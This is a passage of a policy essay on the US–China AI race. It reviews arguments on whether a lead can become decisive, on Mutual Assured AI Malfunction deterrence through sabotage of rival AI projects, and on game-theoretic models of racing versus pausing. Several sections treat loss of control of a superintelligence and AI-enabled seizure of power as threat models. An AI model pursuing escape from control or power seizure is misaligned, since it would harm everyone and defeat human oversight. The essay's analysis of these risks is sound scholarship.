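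There are also theoretical reasons to expect several AI powers. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, argues that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, that physical limits slow the expansion of hardware, and that the gaps between competitors are narrow. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that if each advance takes more data and computing power than the last, the leader has to work harder to move ahead than its rivals do to catch up, especially if the rivals can distil its models. They accept that this argument might fail if AI keeps finding more efficient ways to train AI.

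America's share of computing power is the best reason to doubt that China will always stay close. Automated researchers run on chips, and a country with five times as many chips could run far more of these researchers. Chinese laboratories have kept up with much less computing power, but people were still doing most of the research. Segal expects self-improving AI to widen the gap between the leading powers and everyone else, so middle powers might never catch up, but that could still leave two powers at the top.

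### What could keep a lead from becoming decisive

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the first country to build AGI could dominate the rest. They picture AI progress as a ladder of capability levels. Supporters of racing often assume that a country that reaches a certain rung can dominate everyone below it. However, a country on rung 30 might be able to dominate one on rung 15 but not one on rung 29. In that case, the size of the lead would matter more than who reached a given rung first.

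Nuclear weapons increase the lead a country needs to prevail. To disarm a nuclear power, it must destroy or block nearly every warhead, because even a few remaining warheads could destroy its own cities. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon, writing in 2025, thought countermeasures could defeat such an attack and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the follower starts building its defence late, but a nuclear power already has one. Rendall and colleagues are less confident than Fearon. They compare people who speculate about what a superintelligence could do to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them.

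Industrial capacity also limits how quickly one power could pull ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who concluded from the history of earlier general-purpose technologies that AI is unlikely to bring quick military dominance. Even with brilliant designs, armies need factories to build drones and other weapons in large numbers. Progress in robotics has been comparatively slow, which limits how fast AI can expand those factories. A rival could use the delay, which might last months or years, to catch up.

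A rival could also steal the leader's work. A model's weights are the numbers that store what it has learned, and anyone who copies them gets the model without paying to train it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level cybersecurity scale on which a company at the top level can stop the most determined operations by well-resourced states. In 2025 they put AI companies at level two or three and doubted that a few months of work could raise them to four or five. A thief would still need chips and skilled engineers to use and improve the model, so theft would help China more than a small country.

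Rivals may not even need to steal models. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. As long as companies keep releasing open-weight models, a country with enough chips can download and run one fairly close to the frontier.

Finally, a country has a decisive advantage only if it can control its own AI, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an intelligence explosion would make this harder. The faster the leader pulls ahead, the less time it has to check its systems. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that stopping can therefore be in a state's own interest. Rivals who fear defeat could also sabotage the leading project.

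Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not claim that any of this is conclusive. AI might strengthen a company's security faster than it helps thieves, and it might eventually speed up factories as well. But a leader would have to overcome nearly all of these obstacles before its rivals caught up. A lead of several months does not look long enough at the pace Epoch AI has measured, though it might be if AI research became ten times faster and people could still control the resulting systems.

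### Why a small lead can still cause a war

Rivals act on what they fear the leader can do, and they may overestimate it. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, and that tests of what it can do are often unreliable. Two governments could look at the same seven-month gap and draw opposite conclusions. A government that believed a first strike might soon disarm it would have a reason to fire early in a crisis, even if the belief was wrong.

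Political leaders add to the fear when they describe AI as a contest that only one country can win. Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A Chinese official who took this seriously would have to treat even a modest American lead as a threat. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is racing to build superintelligence yet, but they worry that American efforts to build it first could persuade China to start.

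Some people doubt that a rival would start a war over AI. Governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not destroy a large programme, and bombing the data centres of a nuclear power would be an extreme response to something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and states have fought preventive wars to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. An AI race could also make the existing dispute over Taiwan more dangerous, because much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from there.

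If a small lead cannot bring victory, the leading power has less to gain by breaking an agreement, which favours compromise. But a frightened rival may still refuse to sign, or may strike first, because it cannot be sure how large the lead is.

### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would come from AI research. The case for a single winner would be much stronger if progress on broad tests accelerated year after year while AI took over more of the work from people. If progress stayed steady even after AI was doing most of the research, the case would be much weaker, because using AI to improve AI would have failed to produce the expected acceleration.

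The gap between American and Chinese AI would also help test this view. If it grew from months to years on the hardest tasks, and Chinese laboratories could not use the leader's published methods for lack of chips, that would suggest that computing power had become decisive. A runaway American lead would look unlikely if Chinese models stayed within a few months of American ones even though Chinese laboratories had a fifth of the computing power. Outside inspectors would need access to unreleased models to make this comparison properly.

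For one power to prevail, its lead in software must also become a military lead. Signs of this would include factories that could multiply their weapons output within months, AI companies that could reliably keep out foreign intelligence services, and sensors that could track missile submarines continuously. A government with such sensors would probably keep them secret, so its rivals might have to decide whether to trust an agreement without knowing if their own deterrent still worked.

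## The view that deterrence can keep several powers in balance

Rival powers may not need to trust each other if each can stop any other from gaining lasting dominance. In the first section's terms, deterrence lowers q, the chance that a power that cheats wins permanently. Even a government that would gladly dominate the others has less reason to try if they can wreck its secret project before it is finished.

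The best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They expect rivals to respond with preventive sabotage if any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which a country that attacks first can expect devastating retaliation. However, nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, while MAIM threatens to stop an AI project before its owner can use it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares MAIM to American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so that case provides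 little evidence about sabotage between nuclear powers.

### How the balance is supposed to work

The clearest example of a bid for dominance is fully autonomous AI research and development, which Hendrycks and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion. A country that started one could pull far ahead or lose control of what it had made. Rivals would be in danger either way, so they would have a reason to intervene even if they believed that country's promises. They should leave a data centre alone if it only runs consumer services.

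Rivals would notice a bid by spying and by watching hardware. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of equipment in buildings so large and hot that they are hard to hide or put underground, and most AI companies have weak security. Hendrycks and Khoja add that intelligence agencies don't have to believe in superintelligence to watch these projects, because spying on a rival's technology is already their job.

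A worried state would escalate in steps, starting with espionage and warnings, then moving to covert interference and open cyberattacks, and considering physical strikes only if those failed. Each step would show the rival how seriously the state took the matter and leave time to negotiate before the next one.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe this balance as the default because the major powers can already spy on and damage each other's AI projects, and none would tolerate a rival gaining the power to dominate it. In its simplest form the arrangement needs no treaty, but to maintain it, governments should make clear to each other how they would escalate, place large data centres far from cities, and find ways to tell dangerous projects from ordinary ones.

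But the ability to sabotage a project deters only those who know about the threat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that MAIM works only if the key decision-makers already believe in it. Some evidence suggests that they are starting to. In September 2026, according to *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026), China's minister of state security wrote that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. That is a much milder concern than the fear that American AI will end China's independence. According to *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's review of the debate over MAIM, influential people in China are also more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence.

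### Seeing a bid in time

Radar and satellites can detect a missile launch within minutes, but progress in AI is much harder to detect. Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips and data centres are poor measures of how close a country is to superintelligence. Better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data may matter as much, and outsiders can't see them. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which had cost much less to develop than leading American models, and senior American officials said it had surprised them.

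Arnold worried about false alarms as well as missed breakthroughs. If China stockpiled advanced chips for a national cloud service, for example, Washington might think it was rushing towards superintelligence and order an attack. If real bids for dominance are rare, false alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 suspicious projects are real bids, and an intelligence agency correctly identifies 90 percent of the bids and 90 percent of the harmless projects. It will raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms will be wrong.

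Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes war more likely, but they blame the race to build superintelligence, which would be just as hard to see without MAIM. They also say that in most projections an intelligence recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. Their first reply, about visibility, is only partly convincing, because MAIM would have governments attack based on what they see, so their mistakes do more harm.

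The resources a recursion needs give more support to the case for deterrence. Thousands of automated researchers need chips and electricity, which are harder to hide than a clever algorithm. From outside, though, a data centre running them may look much like one that serves customers, so rivals would need spies or inspectors inside.

Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a determined developer could also spread its computing across many places, hide some of it underground, or move its work after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these defences would take so much time and effort that the developer would become less competitive. This is a good answer while frontier AI needs enormous data centres, but it gets weaker as hardware and algorithms improve, which is why Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect any such deterrence to be temporary.

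### Knowing where the line is

In a nuclear standoff, each side can keep its weapons as long as it doesn't fire them. There is no such obvious line for AI. Wildeford and Delaney describe a "salami slicing problem", in which a country moves towards superintelligence in steps too small to justify an attack. An intelligence recursion, in which machines take over AI research, is a more definite threshold than "AGI", but people could hand over that research one task at a time, and have already begun to.

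The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to frontier AI development, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the proposal depends on rivals being able to detect a certain level of AI progress and, by stopping it, prevent anything smarter. David Abecassis of MIRI warned that a recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI, might take only days or weeks, too little time to respond. Rivals would then have to set an earlier threshold for attacking, when a project looked less dangerous and an attack was harder to justify.

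Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a line can deter without being precise. Nobody knows exactly how destructive a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test the limit. Governments could start with a rough line and clarify it through talks, and inspections would make earlier lines easier to enforce. Delaney similarly points out that Russia doesn't know exactly what would get one of its planes shot down near NATO territory, but the risk still restrains it.

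In both examples, the state can stay well away from the line without giving up much. A government in an AI race can't easily do that, because it may lose the lead it is racing to keep if it pauses out of caution. It would be tempted to get as close to the line as it could, where a vague line is most dangerous.

### Carrying out the threat

A threat of sabotage is credible only if the state making it is willing to face the response. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 allowed for a nuclear reply to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore risk nuclear war even if it sabotaged an American project only by cyberattack. The power grid example from Hendrycks and Khoja raises the same problem, because if fear of retaliation protects American power stations from cyberattack, it may protect American data centres too.

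China might still act if it thought the alternative was permanent subjection. But its fear would have to be very strong, and Wildeford and Delaney doubt that either government would be sure enough about superintelligence to take the risk. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attacks on data centres to seem less extreme once officials understand the danger. They argue that mutual assured destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930.

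Even a believable threat of sabotage may fail to deter. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. The yardstick assumed that a country whose cheating fails ends up where it would be without a deal. But if the powers it cheated wreck the project and then return to the old terms, it loses little except its investment.

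Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat would be useful even against a country determined to race. The country would have to protect itself with money it could have spent on research, and it might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it refused all talks and hardened its sites, its rivals would know what it intended. These effects would slow a race, though they might not stop it.

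Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposed heavier punishment. Governments would publicly agree that any party that gains an advantage by defecting should lose more than it gained. Since human victims might be too weak to punish a winner, Manheim hopes that a future superintelligence would treat the agreement as guidance on how to put things right. This would deter a government only if it believed that its own AI might one day side with the countries the government had cheated.

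A rough calculation shows how reliable deterrence must be. Suppose an unopposed bid has a 90 percent chance of bringing permanent dominance. Rivals have an 80 percent chance of noticing it in time, an 80 percent chance of acting if they notice, and a 70 percent chance of stopping it if they act. They therefore have a 45 percent chance of stopping the bid overall, which reduces its chance of success to about 50 percent. That is the highest q at which a very patient power would keep the deal under the yardstick's starting values, and a less patient power would still cheat.

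Delaney made a similar estimate of whether MAIM will happen. He put the chance that China will expect American superintelligence to disempower it at 70 percent. If it does, he saw a 60 percent chance that China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance of MAIM. The figures are personal judgments, but they show why MAIM is hard to accept as the default, since it depends on three steps that Delaney thinks are each only somewhat likely.

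### Keeping sabotage from becoming war

Nuclear deterrence fails the first time someone uses a nuclear weapon, but MAIM may involve some sabotage even when it is working, because Hendrycks and Khoja see early attacks as a way to tell a rival that it has crossed a line. The target has to understand the message and respond with restraint. That may be hard, because AI infrastructure is closely tied to a country's economy and armed forces, and an attack on it could look like the start of a larger attack.

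Arnold described how fear could push both sides to strike first, even if neither wants a war. Each government might reason that its rival will attack if the rival believes that government is close to superintelligence, so it should attack first. This is the first-strike problem that Powell described.

In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, a Bloomberg Opinion column, Kluth compared the AI race to Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. He also cited the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies holding matches in a room full of petrol. Neither can credibly threaten to burn them both, but each can put pressure on the other by behaving recklessly enough to make an accident more likely. A government that escalates its sabotage of a rival puts pressure on it in the same way.

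Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the country seeking total dominance is the aggressor and the saboteur is defending itself. They also argue that frightened states would attack each other's projects anyway, so it is better to agree on an escalation ladder in advance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that both a race and deterrence risk escalation. An agreed ladder is an improvement if the powers are going to race regardless, but if they might otherwise hold back, announcing that sabotage is legitimate could cause the conflict it is supposed to limit.

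### Why rivals once agreed to stay vulnerable

MAIM lasts only as long as each power can still damage the others' projects, so each government has to accept that its own projects will stay vulnerable. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which Hendrycks and colleagues refer to, is a precedent for accepting this kind of vulnerability. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit themselves to two defensive sites each, with no more than 100 interceptors per site, and in 1974 they reduced the limit to one site.

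Missile defences are most useful to a country that attacks first. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads, and one builds a defence that stops 90 percent of incoming warheads. If its rival attacks with everything, 100 warheads still get through, which is a catastrophe. But if the defended country strikes first and destroys 950 of its rival's warheads, the rival has only 50 left to retaliate with, and five get through. The rival knows this, so it has a reason to build more missiles or to fire early in a crisis. By giving up most of their defences, the two governments reassured each other that neither could attack and escape retaliation.

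The AI equivalent of going without missile defences is to leave AI projects exposed to rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja ask states not to harden AI development in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney includes stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race might support. But security weak enough to let in a rival's spies may also let criminals and hostile small states steal the models, whereas going without missile defences did not make a country's own missiles easier to steal.

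Compliance with the treaty was also easier to check, since missile defences need large radars and have no commercial use. The treaty left cities exposed while each side protected its means of retaliation, for instance by putting missiles in submarines. A country that knew its submarines would survive an attack could wait in a crisis without losing its ability to retaliate. MAIM, by contrast, leaves the AI projects themselves exposed. If armies come to depend on AI, vulnerable data centres could tempt a rival to strike first, much as missiles left in the open would.

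Some of MAIM's critics therefore take a different lesson from the Cold War. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, so that it can deter conflict without disrupting its own technological progress. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Resilience should make governments less nervous about being attacked. But rivals can't stop a project that can survive sabotage, so this approach is safe only if no lead can become decisive or the powers hold back for other reasons.

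Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the two largest nuclear powers agreed to stay vulnerable to each other. The treaty lasted for 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002, largely because of threats from third parties. The US government said that it needed protection from terrorists and smaller hostile states.

### What changes with three or more powers

A larger group of rivals can watch the leader more closely and has more ways to stop it. Under MAIM, any rival may respond, and the first to do so may be the one furthest behind. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason for sabotage than China because Russia, unlike China, can't hope to catch up. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that a country like Russia might even choose preventive war if it could no longer disrupt or steal its rivals' best models. A deal between the United States and China therefore can't settle the matter unless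 it also reassures Russia.

When one state makes a bid for dominance, each of the others may leave the risk of stopping it to someone else. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that a successful bid would mean a loss of 100 for every rival, and that any one of them could certainly stop it by taking a risk equivalent to a loss of 40. A single rival would act. If there are two, each hopes that the other will. In the equilibrium where both follow the same strategy, each acts 60 percent of the time, so there is a 16 percent chance that neither does. With three rivals, the chance that nobody acts rises to about 25 percent.

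The example exaggerates the problem if sabotage often fails, because several attempts are then better than one. Free-riding is also less likely when one state has much more to lose than the others, as Russia might. Rivals could reduce it further by agreeing in advance who will act and by sharing the consequences. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that even allies of a country attempting a recursion would be gravely concerned, because they too would suffer if it lost control of its AI. But an ally that depends on American protection is unlikely to sabotage an American data centre and would probably rely on persuasion.

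Having several rivals also makes it harder to know who is responsible for an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on knowing this, because a developer will fear sabotage whoever might carry it out. They are right about the threat, but attribution still matters after an attack. If Russia sabotaged a data centre and the United States blamed China, the United States might retaliate against the wrong country. Russia could even hope for this, since a conflict between the two leading AI powers would slow both of them.

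Two powers might also combine against a third. In 1963 the Kennedy administration sounded out the Soviet Union about stopping China from getting nuclear weapons. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, showed no interest, and China tested its first bomb the following year. Both superpowers had reasons to fear a nuclear China, but that was not enough to make them act together. In AI, the two leading powers may be more likely to combine with each other than with anyone else. If the United States and China pooled their research and prevented other countries from catching up, they would call it cooperation, but Russia or India could reasonably see it as a bid for joint dominance.

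### What deterrence leaves undecided

Deterrence helps powers compromise by preventing any of them from becoming strong enough to ignore the others. In Fearon's example, it keeps both players' chances of winning close to even, so each still has something to gain from a settlement. But every split between $31 and $69 remains possible. The threat of sabotage can stop one power from taking everything, but negotiators would still have to decide what AI systems should value and whom they should obey.

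Deterrence also favors some priorities over others. Wildeford and Delaney point out that MAIM would lock in the current balance of power, and the United States might not want to give up the chance to make the world more liberal and democratic. A government content with its present position loses less by accepting the balance than one that hoped to improve its position through AI. Delaney adds that people can reasonably disagree about whether a future shared with China is better than one dominated by the United States, and that the answer also depends on how bad a nuclear war would be and how much extra time would help with technical alignment.

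Deterrence may even widen the differences between the powers' AI systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that to stay competitive, each state would want systems that strongly favour it and police its rivals. Training AI for that purpose could make it more likely to seek power, although they concede that states might train such systems even without deterrence. But they also expect deterrence to slow AI development, which would give researchers more time to learn how to control AI.

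Hendrycks and Khoja see the balance as a temporary stage. They hope it will last some years and lead to an agreement that each side can verify. Governments rarely open their laboratories to inspectors without a strong reason, and the prospect of sabotage might be one. A halt to development would also be easier to accept if each power could detect and stop violations.

Others conclude from the same dangers that the powers should build advanced AI in a shared programme under international oversight, before any of them feels threatened enough to attack. That would remove much of the incentive to strike first. But the members would have to agree from the start on whose instructions the shared systems follow, while rivals who only deter each other can postpone that question.

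## The view that fear of losing control will make rivals hold back

A government may also hold back when no rival threatens it, because it fears its own AI. A superintelligence that escaped human control could ruin the country that built it along with everyone else. If governments believed this, winning the race would be worth less to them, and each might prefer to put off building the system it wants most, as long as the others did the same.

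### Why rivals trade safety for speed

The mathematics behind this view goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's level of safety is the chance that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. The larger μ is, the more the race depends on capability rather than risk-taking. Every team has the same level of enmity towards the others, from 0 if it doesn't mind who wins to 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

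When no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, each sets its safety at μ divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, or at 1 if the result is higher. A team in a crowded field will probably lose anyway, so it has less to lose by gambling. With μ at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
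|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information about rivals' capabilities raises the danger because teams that learn they are nearly level cut their precautions to get ahead. This is a problem for deterrence, which depends on rivals watching each other closely. Adding more teams usually raises the danger too. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because a larger field then makes it less likely that a weak and reckless team will win.

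### A model in which pausing can pay

In Armstrong's model, teams adjust their level of safety by degrees. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint by Edward Roussel and six colleagues, models a simpler choice, in which two states either race or pause. Two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so the paper's assumptions deserve a close look.

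In this model, a racing state has a safety level, s, of 0.85, so if it wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe for both sides. A pausing state has a safety level of 1, so there is no such risk if it wins, and it can still win the race to superintelligence, though more slowly. This makes a pause more attractive than a ban would be.

A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does. W, the winner's advantage, is 0 if the loser does just as well and 1 if the loser gets nothing. A catastrophe costs each state C, so if C is 3, it is three times as bad as a safe win is good. Each state's expected payoff is

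(chance of winning) × [s₁ − (1 − s₁)C] + (chance of losing) × [s₂(1 − W) − (1 − s₂)C],

where s₁ is its own safety and s₂ is its rival's.

Let p be a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice. For the leader,

p = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is the size of its lead and σ is technological uncertainty. The laggard has the remaining chance. A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ. Roussel and colleagues explain σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all. But one side always wins in their equations, so σ really measures how much luck decides which side it is.

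Each state then has two thresholds. If its rival pauses, it should pause as well when

C ≥ W(1 − p)(1 − e^(−B))/(1 − s) − 1.

If its rival races, it should pause anyway when

C ≥ sW(1 − p)(e^B − 1)/(1 − s) − 1.

With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the lowest values of C at which each state pauses are as follows:

| | No lead | Lead of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses if the laggard pauses | 1.6 | any cost |
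| Leader pauses even if the laggard races | 8.9 | 1.4 |
| Laggard pauses if the leader pauses | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Laggard pauses even if the leader races | 8.9 | 16.4 |

These thresholds produce four possible worlds. In "Safe Harmony", both states pause because a catastrophe would do too much harm. In "Preemption", both race because each fears defeat more than catastrophe. In "Trust", each state does what it expects the other to do. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races.

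Two evenly matched states with C at 3 are in the world of Trust. If both pause, each can expect 0.5. A state that races alone gets only 0.33, so neither wants to cheat a rival it trusts. But a state that pauses alone gets −0.19, which is worse than the −0.03 it would get if both raced. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 48 percent likely to pause too.

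### The laggard's reason to cheat

If one state has a lead of 0.2 and C stays at 3, the leader's chance of winning rises to 88 percent, and the two states move into the world of Subversion. If both pause, the laggard's expected payoff is 0.12. If the laggard races alone, its chance of winning rises from 12 to 38 percent and its expected payoff rises to 0.15, even after allowing for the catastrophe it might cause. Even knowing that the laggard will race, the leader does better by pausing, with an expected payoff of 0.45, than by racing too, with 0.30.

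This supports the common objection that the country behind has the most reason to break a pause. Racing more than triples its chance of winning, whereas the leader was already likely to win. Its temptation to race also grows with the gap, although under these settings a C above about 4.2 deters it at any gap.

A promise to share the benefits of winning could make a pause stable between states that are not frightened enough to keep it otherwise. In this example, if the loser could count on about 12 percent of the value of winning, the laggard would do equally well by racing or pausing. With a larger share, it would pause. But the laggard would have to believe the promise, which brings back the commitment problem.

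The example can't show where the United States and China stand, because nobody knows how many months of lead a Δ of 0.2 represents. The result also depends on how much luck affects the race. If σ doubles to 0.2, a C of 3 is enough to make both states pause, even with the same lead.

### How bad would a catastrophe have to be?

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, offers a simpler rule for a pause in which nobody builds superintelligence. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of catastrophe exceeds the value of winning divided by the sum of that value and the harm of catastrophe. This threshold is 50 percent if the harm equals the value, 10 percent if the harm is nine times the value, and 1 percent if it is 99 times the value.

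At the 15 percent risk that Roussel and colleagues assume, this rule requires a catastrophe nearly six times as bad as winning is good. Their threshold for evenly matched states is only 1.6 times, largely because they assume a pause ends with somebody winning safely. Governments that expected a pause to last indefinitely, or doubted that it would make AI safe, would need to be much more afraid before they accepted one.

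The 15 percent figure is a judgment that draws on surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on this scale. The surveys show that many researchers are worried, but they don't measure how much riskier a race would be than careful development.

The timing of a deal matters as well. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for RAND, compared careful development with a faster approach that neglects risk. In their basic model, a country gains by rushing alone if

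(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

where A is the payoff for building AGI first, B the payoff for coming second, x the careful country's chance of still coming first, and c the shared cost of the extra risk. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2, the left side is 2.4. If c is 1.4, each country gains 1 by rushing, and the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is above 2.4, they can cooperate, though a mutual race would also be stable.

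Abraham and colleagues then let the countries earn something from ordinary AI in each round until AGI arrives. Suppose that rushing still brings an advantage of 1 when AGI comes and that both countries stick to the approach they choose. With a 10 percent chance of AGI in each round, cooperation is stable if careful development earns at least about 0.11 more per round than rushing. With a 50 percent chance, the difference has to be at least 1. Cooperation is therefore easiest to sustain while AGI still looks distant, which is when governments have the least reason to be afraid.

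### The claim that racing defeats itself

People who want the United States to race to build superintelligence think that it would bring a decisive military advantage and that rational governments know this. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both beliefs for the sake of argument and conclude that a race would then be disastrous even for the country most likely to win it.

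A rival that knows it faces permanent defeat has good reason to attack first. The leading power could avoid this if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, but then it would have nobody to race against. Secrecy would probably fail, and the case for deterrence already depends on that assumption. Rivals might also decide not to attack because they expected to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time for safety.

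Even if the leading power avoids a war, it still has to control the AI it builds. An AI that could defeat every army on earth would be the worst one to lose control of. It would also probably have improved too fast for control methods to keep up, since rivals would have matched slower progress. Even a perfectly obedient system would give the few people in charge of it enough power to overthrow their own government, so an American victory could end the democracy it was supposed to defend.

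The last danger gives citizens and legislators more reason to favor restraint than it gives their leaders, because a president or party secretary who expected to control the system might welcome the extra power.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, as in the Trust world above. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. On these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will too. This is why they think even far-from-perfect inspections could be enough. That conclusion depends heavily on the very large gap between 10 and 2, as the 48 percent in the earlier example shows.

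They also give an example that favours racing. An American government sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If the government considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction, it will build. An agreement would change that decision only if it cut the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 percent.

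### Why fear might not slow a race

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race is under way, the size of the possible catastrophe makes no difference. A state deciding whether to deploy its AI compares leading with following. If the AI has a chance π of being safe, a prize worth V, a catastrophe costing D, and a deployment cost of I, then in a winner-takes-all race

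leader's payoff = πV − (1 − π)D − I,

follower's payoff = −(1 − π)D.

The catastrophe appears in both lines and cancels out, so a state prefers to lead whenever the prize, V, is above I/π. With I = 1 and π = 0.85, it deploys once the prize is worth more than about 1.2. If the catastrophe would mean a loss of 100, deployment is worth the risk only when the prize exceeds 18.8. Between those values, each state deploys even though it expects to be worse off than if nobody had. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

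Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that doesn't attack can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason it has to wait. Waiting doesn't protect a country from a rival's uncontrolled AI in the same way.

The risk of catastrophe cancels out only on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the first state doesn't. If each state could be confident that the other would wait, the catastrophe would count only against deploying, and a larger one would deter them. Tan's model suits the last days of a close race, while the models of a pause suit an earlier time when governments can still choose whether to race. Fear is therefore much more useful for holding rivals back before a race than during it.

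Fear can even speed up a race. A state that trusts its own precautions more than its rival's will want to deploy first to prevent a disaster caused by the rival. Suppose a catastrophe would mean a loss of 10, and the state thinks its own AI has an 85 percent chance of being safe and its rival's 75 percent. Deploying first then reduces the expected loss by 1, which is enough to cover the cost of deployment in the example, so the state would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI.

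### How afraid are governments and the public?

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm of losing control is growing, but their evidence comes from 2023 to 2025. In 2023 more than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause, the Biden administration ordered companies to share the results of safety tests, and 28 countries signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI at Bletchley Park in Britain. Several governments then set up AI safety institutes. Trump later revoked Biden's order, which shows that official concern can also fall.

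*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 63 percent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and only 2 percent said too slowly. The post also cites an October 2025 Yahoo News/YouGov poll in which 53 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would someday destroy humanity. But people who think AI is moving too fast may be worried about their jobs, and neither question measured what they would give up to slow it down.

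The signs from leaders are mixed. Xi now mentions loss of control as a risk, while Trump played down the dangers in his Shenzhen speech. If Trump meant what he said, his C is low, and the models predict he will race. Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent or more and are still building more powerful systems. Their conduct fits Tan's account better than it fits the idea that fear makes people stop.

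The models also treat each state as a single decision-maker, but an American president serves a four-year term and may prefer a boom now to safety under a successor. The post on the prisoner's dilemma concedes that some heads of AI companies might be hoping for a cure for ageing, which would make them less patient than their governments. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge the problem of domestic politics and expect that adding more states to their model would leave less room for a stable pause. If the United States and China both paused, Russia or a well-funded third country would be in the laggard's position.

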